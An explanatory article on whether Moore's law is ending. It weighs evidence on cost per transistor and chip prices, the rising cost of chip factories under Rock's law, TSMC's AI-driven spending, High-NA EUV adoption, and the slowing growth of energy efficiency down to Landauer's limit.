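Dan Hutcheson of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, who describes himself as a champion of Moore's law for over 40 years, declared it dead in October 2025. His column, *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, has the same title as the 2022 paper but makes a different argument. He writes that wafer cost per unit area now rises faster than transistor density, so shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper. He thinks shrinking can still make chips more valuable.

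Hutcheson argues in *Moore's Law broken?* that inflation of 4 percent a year compounds to about 8.2 percent over two years, so cost per transistor must rise if density grows only 7 percent over the same period. This is true in current dollars, but general inflation can't raise the real cost of a transistor. If wafer prices rise exactly as fast as other prices, a 7 percent density gain still makes each transistor 6.5 percent cheaper after inflation. Hutcheson's better point is that processing also gets more complex, which pushes wafer costs up faster than prices in general.

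He also recalls a test Moore proposed in the 1990s, under which the law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30 percent, presumably from one node to the next. If density doubled, a 30 percent rise would still make each transistor 35 percent cheaper, so Moore apparently required a large saving. A 50 percent rise at A14 would fail his test even if density doubled.

### The dispute over 28 nanometres

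More than a decade ago, some people in the industry thought the savings from shrinking transistors had ended. Or-Bach (2012), in *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?*, argued that it was, using a chart from the consultancy IBS. By 2014 he was calling 28 nanometres the last node of Moore's law, after which chipmakers could make transistors smaller but not cheaper (Design & Reuse, *28 nm*, 2014). Or-Bach ran a company that developed stacked chips, an alternative to shrinking, so he had a commercial interest in the claim.

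Some of the largest buyers behaved as if he was right. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node and stayed on 28 nanometres for their graphics processors from 2011 until 2016. In 2015 a Samsung marketing director said that cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nanometres and would keep rising.

The best objection to the charts of rising costs was that they weren't independent evidence. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out that they all came from one IBS report built on a model. Intel was meanwhile telling its investors that its costs were falling as fast as ever. Siemens published a middle view, that costs had stopped falling at 20, 16 and 14 nanometres but would fall again at 10.

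Flamm offers a way to reconcile the two camps. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, the plates that carry its patterns. A set costs the same however many wafers the customer makes. At 130 nanometres a set cost $450,000 to $700,000. At 14 nanometres it cost $10 million to $18 million, while processing a wafer cost roughly $6,000 to $10,000. A customer who needs 1,000 wafers would pay $10,000 to $18,000 per wafer for masks, more than for processing. Over 100,000 wafers, the same masks would add only $100 to $180 per wafer. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year, so its transistors could get cheaper at nodes where a small customer's became more expensive.

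Intel's figures also have problems. In 2012 the company told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen about 30 percent a year in the early 2000s. In 2015 it reported declines of 12 to 18 percent a year for much the same period, followed by faster declines. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from measuring the density of real chips to using a theoretical density that ignores the space wiring takes up. Intel also delivered its 10-nanometre node in 2019 instead of 2017. Even if its cost projection for that node was right, the delay reduced the yearly decline from 21 percent to 9.7 percent.

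Milind Shah of Google later sided with Or-Bach. His figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, show that cost per transistor fell by 30 percent with each node until 28 nanometres and has stayed flat since. For companies that buy from foundries, the evidence probably best supports a long plateau after 28 nanometres, which also fits Bajarin's account of a curve that was flat before it rose.

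### What buyers paid for chips

Chip prices are easier to observe than costs, but comparing them over time is hard because the chips keep changing. Economists deal with this by estimating a quality-adjusted price, the price of a chip with fixed characteristics. Flamm compared Intel's list prices for desktop processors in pairs of neighbouring months, fitting an equation of the form

ln(price) = a + d × (1 in the later month, 0 in the earlier) + b₁ × ln(clock speed) + b₂ × ln(number of cores) + …

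The later terms cover features such as on-chip memory and power use. The coefficient d then measures how much the price changed for a chip of the same quality. Chaining 162 such pairs gives a price index from 1996 to 2014.

| Period | Yearly change in quality-adjusted price |
|---|---|
| September 1998 to December 2001 | −71.5% |
| December 2001 to April 2004 | −49.6% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | −9.6% |
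| January 2006 to January 2009 | −35.4% |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | −13.3% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | −3.5% |

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel reached the opposite conclusion from the same price lists. They found that prices fell about 42 percent a year both in 2000–04 and in 2009–13. They objected that official statistics follow each model's listed price over time, and so can miss the improvement when a better chip replaces an old one at the same price. They therefore used only prices from a model's first year and adjusted for quality using only its score on standard software tests. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* explains their objection for general readers.

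That single measure seems to cause the disagreement. Sawyer and So found similarly steep declines using first-year prices, but the declines became much smaller when they added chip characteristics to the test scores. Flamm explains why with a simulated market in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10. The equation with all the characteristics estimated the fall correctly, while the one with speed alone gave $75. Characteristics affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so leaving them out distorts the estimate.

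Flamm's argument is stronger, but a price index doesn't directly measure manufacturing cost. From 2010 Intel sought to raise its profit margins while its rival AMD was weak, so some of the slowdown may have come from Intel keeping savings instead of passing them on. That can't be the whole explanation, because memory chip prices, which Intel did not control, also began falling more slowly. Korean export and producer prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell 31 to 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then stayed roughly flat until 2016. Korean prices for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, fell 27 to 29 percent a year in the first period and 6 to 13 percent a year in the second.

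### Why dearer transistors may matter less than they seem

TSMC's prices include a large profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). At that average, a $30,000 wafer costs about $10,000 to make. If an A14 wafer costs 23 percent more to make, about $12,400, the manufacturing cost per transistor does not change. Selling that wafer for $45,000 would give TSMC a margin of 72 percent, which is high but not absurd. The whole 22 percent increase in price per transistor could in principle be profit.

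Production costs are probably rising too. TSMC (2026) told investors in April that the start of N2 production would take 2 to 3 percentage points off its margin for the year, so N2 wafers then cost more to make, relative to their price, than its other wafers. How the price divides between production costs and margin matters to buyers mainly in the future, since a strong competitor could force TSMC's margin down but could not make the processing steps cheaper.

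New nodes also become cheaper to run over time, as yields rise with experience and the owner finishes writing off the equipment. Comparing A14 in its first year with N2 in its third therefore makes A14 look worse than it will later. For now, though, TSMC is not passing these savings on. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC plans to raise prices on both old and new nodes at the start of 2027. If N2 wafers went up by 10 percent to $33,000, the premium for an A14 transistor would shrink from 22 to 11 percent, but no transistor would be cheaper.

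Designers can also cut cost by splitting a large die into smaller ones. If defects land at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = exp(−die area × defects per unit of area)

In 大原's figures, 53 of 93 dies work, which corresponds to about 0.09 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 57 percent of 600-square-millimetre dies work, compared with 87 percent of dies a quarter of that size. Building the same chip from four small dies would use about a third less silicon per working transistor, which more than offsets a 22 percent price rise.

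This is a one-time gain, and designers can make the same split on N2, so it favours A14 only while A14 has more defects. The real saving is also less than a third, because manufacturers already sell some large dies as lesser models with the faulty parts switched off. Joining dies also costs money. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a report that TSMC may raise the price of its main advanced packaging technology by up to 20 percent, and adds that Nvidia's two-die Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

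Buyers may accept more expensive transistors if they use less electricity. Hutcheson estimates that chips make up about half the value of a data centre, so if every chip cost 22 percent more, the whole data centre would cost about 11 percent more. Where the power supply is fixed, the more expensive chips would still lower the cost of computing if they did over 11 percent more work per joule. Bajarin says AI companies now judge hardware by measures like throughput per watt, and that paying more is clearly worthwhile for them. He doubts that leading-edge chipmaking could have kept its pace without these companies.

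Phone makers benefit less from paying for the newest process. The News International reports that Apple plans to use the A14 process in high-end iPhones in 2028, while Qualcomm and MediaTek, which face weak demand for handsets, will probably stay on 2 nanometres for another generation. Nvidia and AMD also held back at 20 nanometres, when graphics processors were not yet valuable enough to justify the extra cost. When a customer holds back, the foundry has fewer wafers over which to spread the cost of its next factory.

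## Rock's law: the rising price of a chip factory

Rock's law holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. The price of lithography machines has risen at about that rate for half a century, but the cost of a fixed amount of factory capacity has lately doubled every six or seven years. Bajarin estimates that a fab that can process 50,000 N2 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion, and its owner spends nearly all of that before selling a chip. Most chipmakers cannot afford even this slower rise. Three companies remain at the leading edge, and spending on AI largely pays for their new plants.

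### Where the rule came from

Arthur Rock, an American investor, found backing for the engineers who left William Shockley's transistor company in the 1950s, and a decade later he helped some of them set up Intel. *The price of independence*, from the IET, a British engineering society, credits him with Rock's law, also called Moore's second law. *Running Faster* reports a 1975 joke in Intel's boardroom that the second law would eventually kill the first.

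The figures in this story are muddled. According to the IET, Rock noticed in the late 1990s that the bill had risen from $12,000 in the late 1960s to $12 million. That thousandfold rise is ten doublings in about 30 years, or one every three years instead of the four in Rock's law. $12 million would also have been too little to equip a fab, since a single advanced lithography machine cost around $10 million by 2002. The figures make more sense as the price of one machine, and Ross words the law as a rule about tools.

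Ross also recorded the main objection to the rule in 2003, that fab costs had levelled off in the late 1990s. Meanwhile, fab cost per transistor produced had fallen steeply, and that ratio arguably matters more for Moore's law. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) likewise argued that more expensive fabs had made transistors cheaper. While each node doubled density, chipmakers could afford much more expensive plants.

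### What the money buys

Lithography machines are the most expensive tools in a fab. *The Fab visualizations* puts an ordinary EUV machine at around $180 million when it entered production fabs, and a High-NA machine at nearly $380 million.

| Year | Machine | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Projection aligner | over $100,000 |
| 1990 | 365-nanometre stepper | just over $1 million |
| 2002 | 193-nanometre scanner | $10 million |
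| 2018 | EUV scanner | $180 million |
| 2024 | High-NA EUV scanner | $380 million |

From 1974 to 2024, the price of the best machine rose about 3,800-fold, which is 11.9 doublings, or one every 4.2 years. Ross's version of the law, which is about tools, has therefore held up well for this one kind of tool.

Newer machines also do far more work, so their prices exaggerate the rise in the cost of printing. The IET says a scanner exposes one layer on one wafer about every 30 seconds. If it ran 80 percent of the time for five years, it would make 4.2 million exposures, so a price of $200 million would come to about $48 per exposure. The IET says a fab needs ten such machines, plus cheaper, older types. Ten would cost $2 billion, or 7 percent of the price of Bajarin's N2 plant. A leading-edge fab of that size probably needs more than ten, but even 30 would account for about a fifth of the total.

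Most of the remaining cost is for other tools. Between exposures, machines deposit films, etch them, polish them, clean the wafer and inspect it, and each new material or wiring layer adds steps. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) described how chipmakers had moved from the early combination of silicon, oxide and aluminium to seven layers of copper wiring, tantalum barriers and silicon strained to speed up the current. He noted that the prices of most types of chipmaking equipment followed an exponential curve. An evaporator, which coats wafers with metal, cost a few thousand dollars in the early 1970s and $4 million to $5 million by 2005.

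All these tools stand in a clean room, a hall with constantly filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a die. A process with more steps needs more machines and therefore a larger clean room, even if the fab handles the same number of wafers.

A chipmaker can save a lot by reusing old tools at a new node. At the last major transition, chipmakers reused 60 to 70 percent of their equipment, but Bajarin says the rate is collapsing at the newest nodes because nanosheet transistors and backside power make much of the existing equipment obsolete. If reuse fell from 65 to 20 percent, a chipmaker would have to buy 80 percent of its tools instead of 35 percent.

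Tools that can't make N2 wafers can still make wafers for older nodes, though, and those have plenty of buyers. N5 and N7 together brought in 38 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电法说会*, a report by 张雅琦 (2026) on the company's October investor conference. TSMC is also converting N5 equipment in Taiwan to make N3 chips, which use the same basic type of transistor. So poor reuse mainly increases the cash a chipmaker needs to start a new node, rather than making the old line worthless.

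### Testing the rule

In 2015 Samsung announced a $14 billion plant for memory and processors. Eleven years at Rock's rate is 2.75 doublings, so a comparable plant in 2026 should cost

14 × 2^(11/4) = $94 billion

which is more than three times what Bajarin estimates for an N2 plant of 50,000 wafers a month.

This apparent failure of the rule could come entirely from plant size. An announced price covers whatever size of plant the company has decided to build, and the cost of a fab rises roughly in proportion to the number of wafers it can process. At $29 billion per 50,000 wafers a month, $94 billion would pay for a plant that processed 162,000, so a chipmaker could satisfy Rock's law by building a fab about three times as big.

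Some announcements cover several fabs, while others cover only the first phase of a site. Morningstar (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, which covers a whole campus. Costs can also differ between a fab in Arizona and one in Taiwan, even if they make the same chips. According to 张雅琦, TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years.

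A fair test keeps capacity fixed. Bajarin estimates that 50,000 wafers a month of capacity cost about $16 billion at N5, which entered production in 2020, and $28 billion to $30 billion at N2, which followed about five and a half years later. Taking the middle of the N2 range,

T = 5.5 × ln 2 / ln(29 / 16) = 6.4 years

The two ends of the range give 6.1 and 6.8 years. Had Rock's law held, the N2 plant would have cost $41.5 billion.

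These figures are in current dollars, as is usual with Rock's law. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so after inflation the doubling time is closer to ten years. The estimate is also based on two points from one analyst's model, and a different pair of nodes could give a noticeably different rate. Still, the N2 plant would have to cost over 40 percent more than Bajarin estimates to fit the four-year rule.

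Although factory costs have grown more slowly, the factory cost per transistor rose by about a fifth between N5 and A16. This measure reassured people in 2003, but it is now rising because density no longer doubles with each node. The factory cost of each wafer rose 81 percent between N5 and N2, and A16 needs about the same investment per wafer as N2. Bajarin's transistor costs, combined with press estimates of wafer prices, imply that an A16 wafer carries only about 50 percent more working transistors than an N5 wafer.

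### Filling the plant

A fab costs much the same to own whether it is busy or idle. Its owner writes the cost off over several years, charging part of it to each wafer. *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (TechSoda, 2026) cites an analyst who expects TSMC to finish writing off its first N3 equipment in 2027, five years after the node went into production. A plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month processes 3 million in five years. Writing off the plant's whole price over that time would give the following charge per wafer.

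| Plant | Cost | Charge per wafer, full | Charge per wafer, half empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | $16 billion | $5,300 | $10,700 |
| N2 | $29 billion | $9,700 | $19,300 |

The true charge is somewhat lower, because buildings last longer than five years and chipmakers reuse some tools. Even so, if TSMC earned its average margin on an N2 wafer, the wafer would cost about $10,000 to make, and a $9,700 charge would leave almost nothing for materials, staff and electricity. TSMC must therefore earn a below-average margin on N2 wafers while the equipment is new, and Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that the start of N2 production pulled the company's margin down in the third quarter.

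A chipmaker has to sell $18 billion of N2 wafers a year, at $30,000 each, to fill such a plant. A company with half the demand could build a smaller fab, but it would spread the cost of developing the process over fewer wafers and use its tools less evenly.

Moore wrote in 2006 that capital costs were rising faster than revenue. The industry's revenue had grown about a hundredfold since Intel's founding in 1968, doubling every 5.4 years. If the cost of a fab doubled every four years, that cost as a share of the industry's revenue would double about every 15 years, and the industry could support fewer and fewer fabs unless each one made more chips.

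Moore also explained why companies kept paying for new factories. Chipmakers, he said, sell real estate, at a price that had stayed near $1 billion an acre for as long as he had been in the business. A company using an old process fits fewer transistors on each acre and makes slower products, a combination he called "competitively catastrophic". His figure remains surprisingly close to today's prices. An acre is the area of about 57,000 300-millimetre wafers, so at $30,000 a wafer, TSMC's N2 silicon sells for $1.7 billion an acre in current dollars.

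Companies have dropped out all the same. Counting those that mass-produce logic chips, and matching Intel's processes to their nearest equivalents, gives this picture:

| Node | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 14 nanometres | GlobalFoundries, Intel, Samsung, SMIC, TSMC, UMC | 6 |
| 7 nanometres | Intel, Samsung, SMIC, TSMC | 4 |
| 2 nanometres | Intel, Samsung, TSMC | 3 |

GlobalFoundries and UMC stopped developing leading-edge nodes in 2018. Money doesn't explain every gap in the table, because export controls keep EUV machines from the Chinese company SMIC. GlobalFoundries and UMC still make chips on older nodes, many of them for cars and household electronics, where a smaller transistor adds little value, so dropping out was not the catastrophe Moore described. But they gave up the largest part of the market. Nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79 percent of TSMC's wafer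 revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Foundries have so far kept leading-edge manufacturing available to chip designers that don't own a fab. Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Broadcom could hardly afford a leading-edge fab each, but their combined orders fill TSMC's. This arrangement leaves them all dependent on one supplier.

Elon Musk may enter the industry with Terafab, a fab he plans to build in Texas. *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC is discussing whether to use some of Terafab's capacity. C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, insists that his company would have to operate any fab they shared. Musk has said that TSMC could perhaps sublease part of the site "but nothing more than that". Terafab is weak evidence that money alone can create a fourth competitor, because a tenant is already under discussion before the fab has made any chips.

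### A machine that chipmakers can put off

High-NA EUV is an example of a tool that chipmakers think costs too much. If both machines run at the same speed, each exposure on a $380 million high-NA machine must replace about two on a $200 million machine to cover the higher price. Replacing an exposure also saves the etching and deposition that go with it, but the high-NA machine's smaller exposure area is a disadvantage for large AI dies.

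Intel was the first to use High-NA EUV machines for a high-volume logic product. In *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), ASML announced in July that Intel was using them on certain layers of some laptop processors made on its 18A node. Intel can print the same layers on ordinary EUV machines with matching yields, so for now the new machines add output and experience but are not essential to the product.

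TSMC had long argued that ordinary EUV would remain cheaper for some years. In *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, van Gerven (2026) reports that the company had ruled out High-NA for A13 and A12, both due in 2029, before committing in September to use it in production from 2030. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／High-NA規劃2030年導入*, Wei explained that a new tool must combine good technology with a reasonable cost and, above all, maturity, and that High-NA will meet those conditions by 2030. He denied that starting later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage.

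Memory makers may move sooner. SK Hynix aims to use High-NA to mass-produce DRAM in 2028, according to a company statement carried by Euronext, and Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help address the chip* gives the same year for Samsung's DRAM. Van Gerven reports 2030 for Samsung without naming a product, so that date may refer to logic chips.

| Company | Use of High-NA | Start |
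|---|---|---|
| Intel | some layers of 18A | already shipping by July 2026 |
| Intel | 14A | 2028 |
| SK Hynix | DRAM | 2028 |
| Samsung | DRAM | 2028 |
| Samsung | probably logic | 2030 |
| TSMC | advanced logic nodes | 2030 |

The small exposure area should be temporary. ASML and TSMC are leading an effort to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, so that designers of large chips won't have to join two exposures (ASML, 2026). They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. ASML expects the larger masks to lower chipmaking costs, which suggests that TSMC will use High-NA sparingly until the new masks are in production.

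TSMC's decision also helps explain why factory costs have risen more slowly than machine prices. ASML can double the price of its best scanner, but chipmakers decide how many to buy. TSMC, the largest chipmaker, will have waited about six years after Intel received the first one.

### AI customers pay for the factories

TSMC is spending more than ever in 2026, although Rock's law was expected to end in a shortage of money. In July the company raised its capital budget for the year by $8 billion, to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and in October it kept that range. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach the low end of the budget it has to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40 percent more than in the third.

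TSMC said it was too early to give a figure for its capital spending in 2027. It said it would spend significantly more over 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, and that it expected spending to keep rising with customer demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts' average estimate for 2027 was $75 billion in October, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

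TSMC is paying for the largest building programme in its history out of its sales. It expected revenue to grow 44 percent in 2026, and high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter. That quarter its operations generated about NT$920 billion in cash, and it spent less than half of that, NT$443 billion, on capital projects. It still held cash and securities worth $126 billion. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that the company is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, when four or five used to be normal.

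Because of Rock's law, the same spending still buys less capacity. At Bajarin's prices, $62 billion would pay for 107,000 wafers a month of new N2 capacity if TSMC spent it on nothing else, compared with 194,000 at N5 prices.

Chip factories now depend on the budgets of a few companies because they rely on AI customers. Morningstar attributes TSMC's July increase to large cloud companies raising their budgets for 2027. In October the magazine Bits&Chips reported that those companies' capital spending would exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. A $29 billion fab is less than 2% of that, so TSMC has good reason to build as long as the cloud companies don't cut their budgets.

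Wei told investors that TSMC takes the precaution of sending its own teams to check the progress of American data centres and their power supply, instead of relying on customers' orders alone. But TSMC has also loosened its old rule of adding no more capacity at a node once it has reached its target, and is now building three more N3 fabs. That is a sensible response to strong demand, but it exposes the company to larger losses if the demand doesn't last.

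AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, after TSMC had set out these plans, so its October guidance does not account for the fall. The company usually announces its budget for the new year in January. TSMC depends little on the stock market because it pays for its fabs out of its own cash flow. Its customers are more exposed, since some of them borrow or sell shares to buy chips. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, had warned in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would soon be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending because of funding costs.

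The effect on chip output would take longer. The extra N3 fab that TSMC announced for Tainan in October 2026 should start production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later, so cancelling similar projects in early 2027 would hardly reduce chip supply before the second half of 2028. In the meantime, TSMC would be finishing the plants it had already begun. If customers wanted only half the wafers from a new N2 plant, the factory cost per wafer would exceed $19,000.

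## Koomey's law: computation per unit of energy

Where electricity is scarce, a chip's energy efficiency, the computation it does per joule, matters as much as its price. Efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years for half a century, the rate in Koomey's law, but since 2000 it has doubled about every two and a half years. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that today's transistor technology can become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. At recent rates of improvement, chips would reach that level in the early 2040s.

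### Dennard scaling

A chip signals a 1 by charging up a wire and the transistor gates connected to it, and a 0 by draining them. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V and draining it again turns an energy of CV² into heat. A circuit that does this f times a second therefore uses a power of

P = C × V² × f

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to this product when engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. The table compares this scaling over one process node, a 30 percent shrink, with the same shrink at a fixed voltage and clock speed.

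| Quantity after one node (before = 1) | Dennard's recipe | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulation thickness | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage V | 0.7 | 1 |
| Energy per switch, CV² | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed f | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor, CV²f | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 1.43 |

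Under Dennard scaling, each transistor's power falls in proportion to its area. With each new node, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and runs them 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter. Each switch takes about a third of the energy, so the chip does 2.9 times as much work per joule. Efficiency would then double every 1.3 years if a new node arrived every two years, and every 1.9 years if it arrived every three. Koomey's figure of 1.57 years lies between the two. Dennard scaling can't explain the whole trend, though, because Koomey's data begin in 1946, when computers used vacuum tubes.

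### Leakage and dark silicon

The recipe failed because of the threshold, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. When engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes too slow. But a transistor still leaks some current below its threshold, and an ideal one at room temperature leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts engineers take off the threshold. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power, when features measured a micrometre, to about 10 percent at 100 nanometres.

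By around 2005 engineers could not practically lower the threshold much further, and the supply voltage almost stopped falling. It is still about 0.7 volts. Clock speeds had climbed from a few megahertz to 3 or 4 gigahertz by the early 2000s but have not improved in nearly two decades, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 when it could not keep such designs cool.

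With the voltage and clock fixed, each new node increases the power per square millimetre by a factor of 1.43. If designers can't remove the extra heat, they can run only 70 percent of the transistors at once after one node and a quarter after four. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. The real losses have been smaller, because voltages still fell slowly and cooling improved. An H100 draws 700 watts, compared with 100 to 200 for an ordinary processor. Dark silicon also gave designers a reason to specialise, because if they can power only part of a chip at a time, they lose little by giving some of it to circuits that do one job very efficiently. AI accelerators follow the same logic.

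Engineers later got leakage under control, but this did not bring back Dennard scaling. Ho and colleagues calculate that in a chip with 80 billion transistors, as many as the H100 has, leakage alone would use 520 watts with the older flat transistors but about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs. Industry forecasts from the early 2000s that leakage would overtake all other power use within the decade were therefore wrong. But the 60-millivolt rule depends on temperature, not on the transistor's shape, so the voltage stayed where it was.

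Shrinking transistors still saves energy because it lowers their capacitance. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) notes that CV² keeps falling with each node even though V has effectively stopped falling. The right-hand column of the table shows this as a 30 percent saving per node, which would double efficiency about every 3.9 years if nodes came every two years. Chip efficiency has grown faster than this since 2000, so designers must have found a good part of the gains in other ways.

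### How fast efficiency has grown

Koomey and his colleagues did not analyze the years after 2000 separately in their 2011 paper. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years in that period. At that pace, it rises 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the rate in the 2011 paper. AMD's data for 2008 to 2016 match the slower trend almost exactly.

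Both figures describe computers at full load, which most computers seldom reach. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD argued that the energy most computers use while idle or on standby matters more, and that efficiency in typical use was improving faster than at peak. Some caution is warranted because Naffziger worked for AMD and the company supplied the data, but the point is reasonable for laptops. It matters much less for an AI data centre, whose owner tries to keep expensive accelerators busy all day.

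*Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the highest energy efficiency among supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. Power use grows when performance grows faster than efficiency, and these rates imply that it doubles every 1 / (1/1.85 − 1/2.29) = 9.6 years.

AI accelerators improved faster for a time. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*To Store or To Regenerate?*, 2026) divided the rated power of Nvidia's data-centre chips by their speed in FP16, the 16-bit number format common in AI. Energy per trillion operations fell from 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016 to 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. They fitted a decline of 31 percent a year, which halves the energy every 1.9 years.

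That average combines a fast period with a much slower one. Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years and 2.9-fold in the next four, so the doubling time went from 1.2 years to 2.6. The early burst came from Tensor Cores, circuits built only to multiply matrices, which Nvidia began to add in 2017. A designer can introduce such circuits only once. If each chip is rated at its lowest supported precision, energy per operation falls faster, by 42 percent a year, but much of that extra gain comes from shorter numbers and is also a one-time gain.

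| What was measured | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds at peak output | 1946 to 2009 | 1.57 years |
| The same data, later years only | after 2000 | 2.6 years |
| Most efficient supercomputers | 2008 to 2023 | 2.29 years |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, FP16, P100 to A100 | 2016 to 2020 | 1.2 years |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, FP16, A100 to B200 | 2020 to 2024 | 2.6 years |

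### The Green500 has stalled

The Green500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their energy efficiency on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of equations in FP64, the 64-bit format scientists use for precise work. The best score rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, according to Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*. It doubled about every two and a half years.

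Since then the record has grown only 12 percent in about three years. At that rate it would take some 18 years to double. KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, led the list in November 2025, in June 2026 with 73.3 billion operations per joule (TOP500, 2026), and in November 2026 (ITPro, *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, 2026). None of the ten most efficient machines changed position between June and November 2026.

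This mostly reflects what chipmakers and buyers now want, rather than the end of Koomey's law. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, conclude that FP64 became a lower priority for Nvidia. FP64 speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on which chips they counted, while FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years. The list supports this. At Taiwan's national computing centre, a machine with Nvidia's H200 performs 36.8 billion FP64 operations per joule, while one with the newer B200 performs only 31.5 billion.

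Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2026 were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, because AI data centres are taking most of the chips.

Scores at the top of the list also depend partly on careful tuning. Machines built around the H100 score from 31 to 68 billion. KAIROS draws only 46 kilowatts. The runner-up has the same design, and TOP500 (2025) attributes its slightly lower score to its larger size. Germany's JUPITER uses the same kind of chip but draws 15.8 megawatts, and it scores 14 percent below KAIROS.

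Nvidia's Rubin will probably raise the record only modestly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists it at 200 trillion FP64 operations per second when multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in Linpack. Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the chip's power draw at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The accelerator alone would therefore perform 87 to 111 billion operations per joule, and a full system would perform fewer because its processors, network and cooling also use power.

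### Landauer's principle

Physics sets a floor under the energy of ordinary computing. Rolf Landauer, also at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, so its entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. Most physicists accept this principle, though some philosophers of physics think the usual derivations are circular. Experimenters first measured the heat from a single erased bit in 2012, and in 2016 a team flipped a magnetic bit using 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than 50%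 above the minimum.

Ordinary logic constantly erases bits. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Reversible computing avoids such losses and could in principle use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit.

Landauer's minimum applies only to infinitely slow erasure, and faster erasure takes more energy. Reliability also takes more energy, because heat can flip a switch. The chance that it flips one held in place by an energy E is roughly exp(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum, that chance is exp(−ln 2), or one half, so the switch could not reliably hold a bit.

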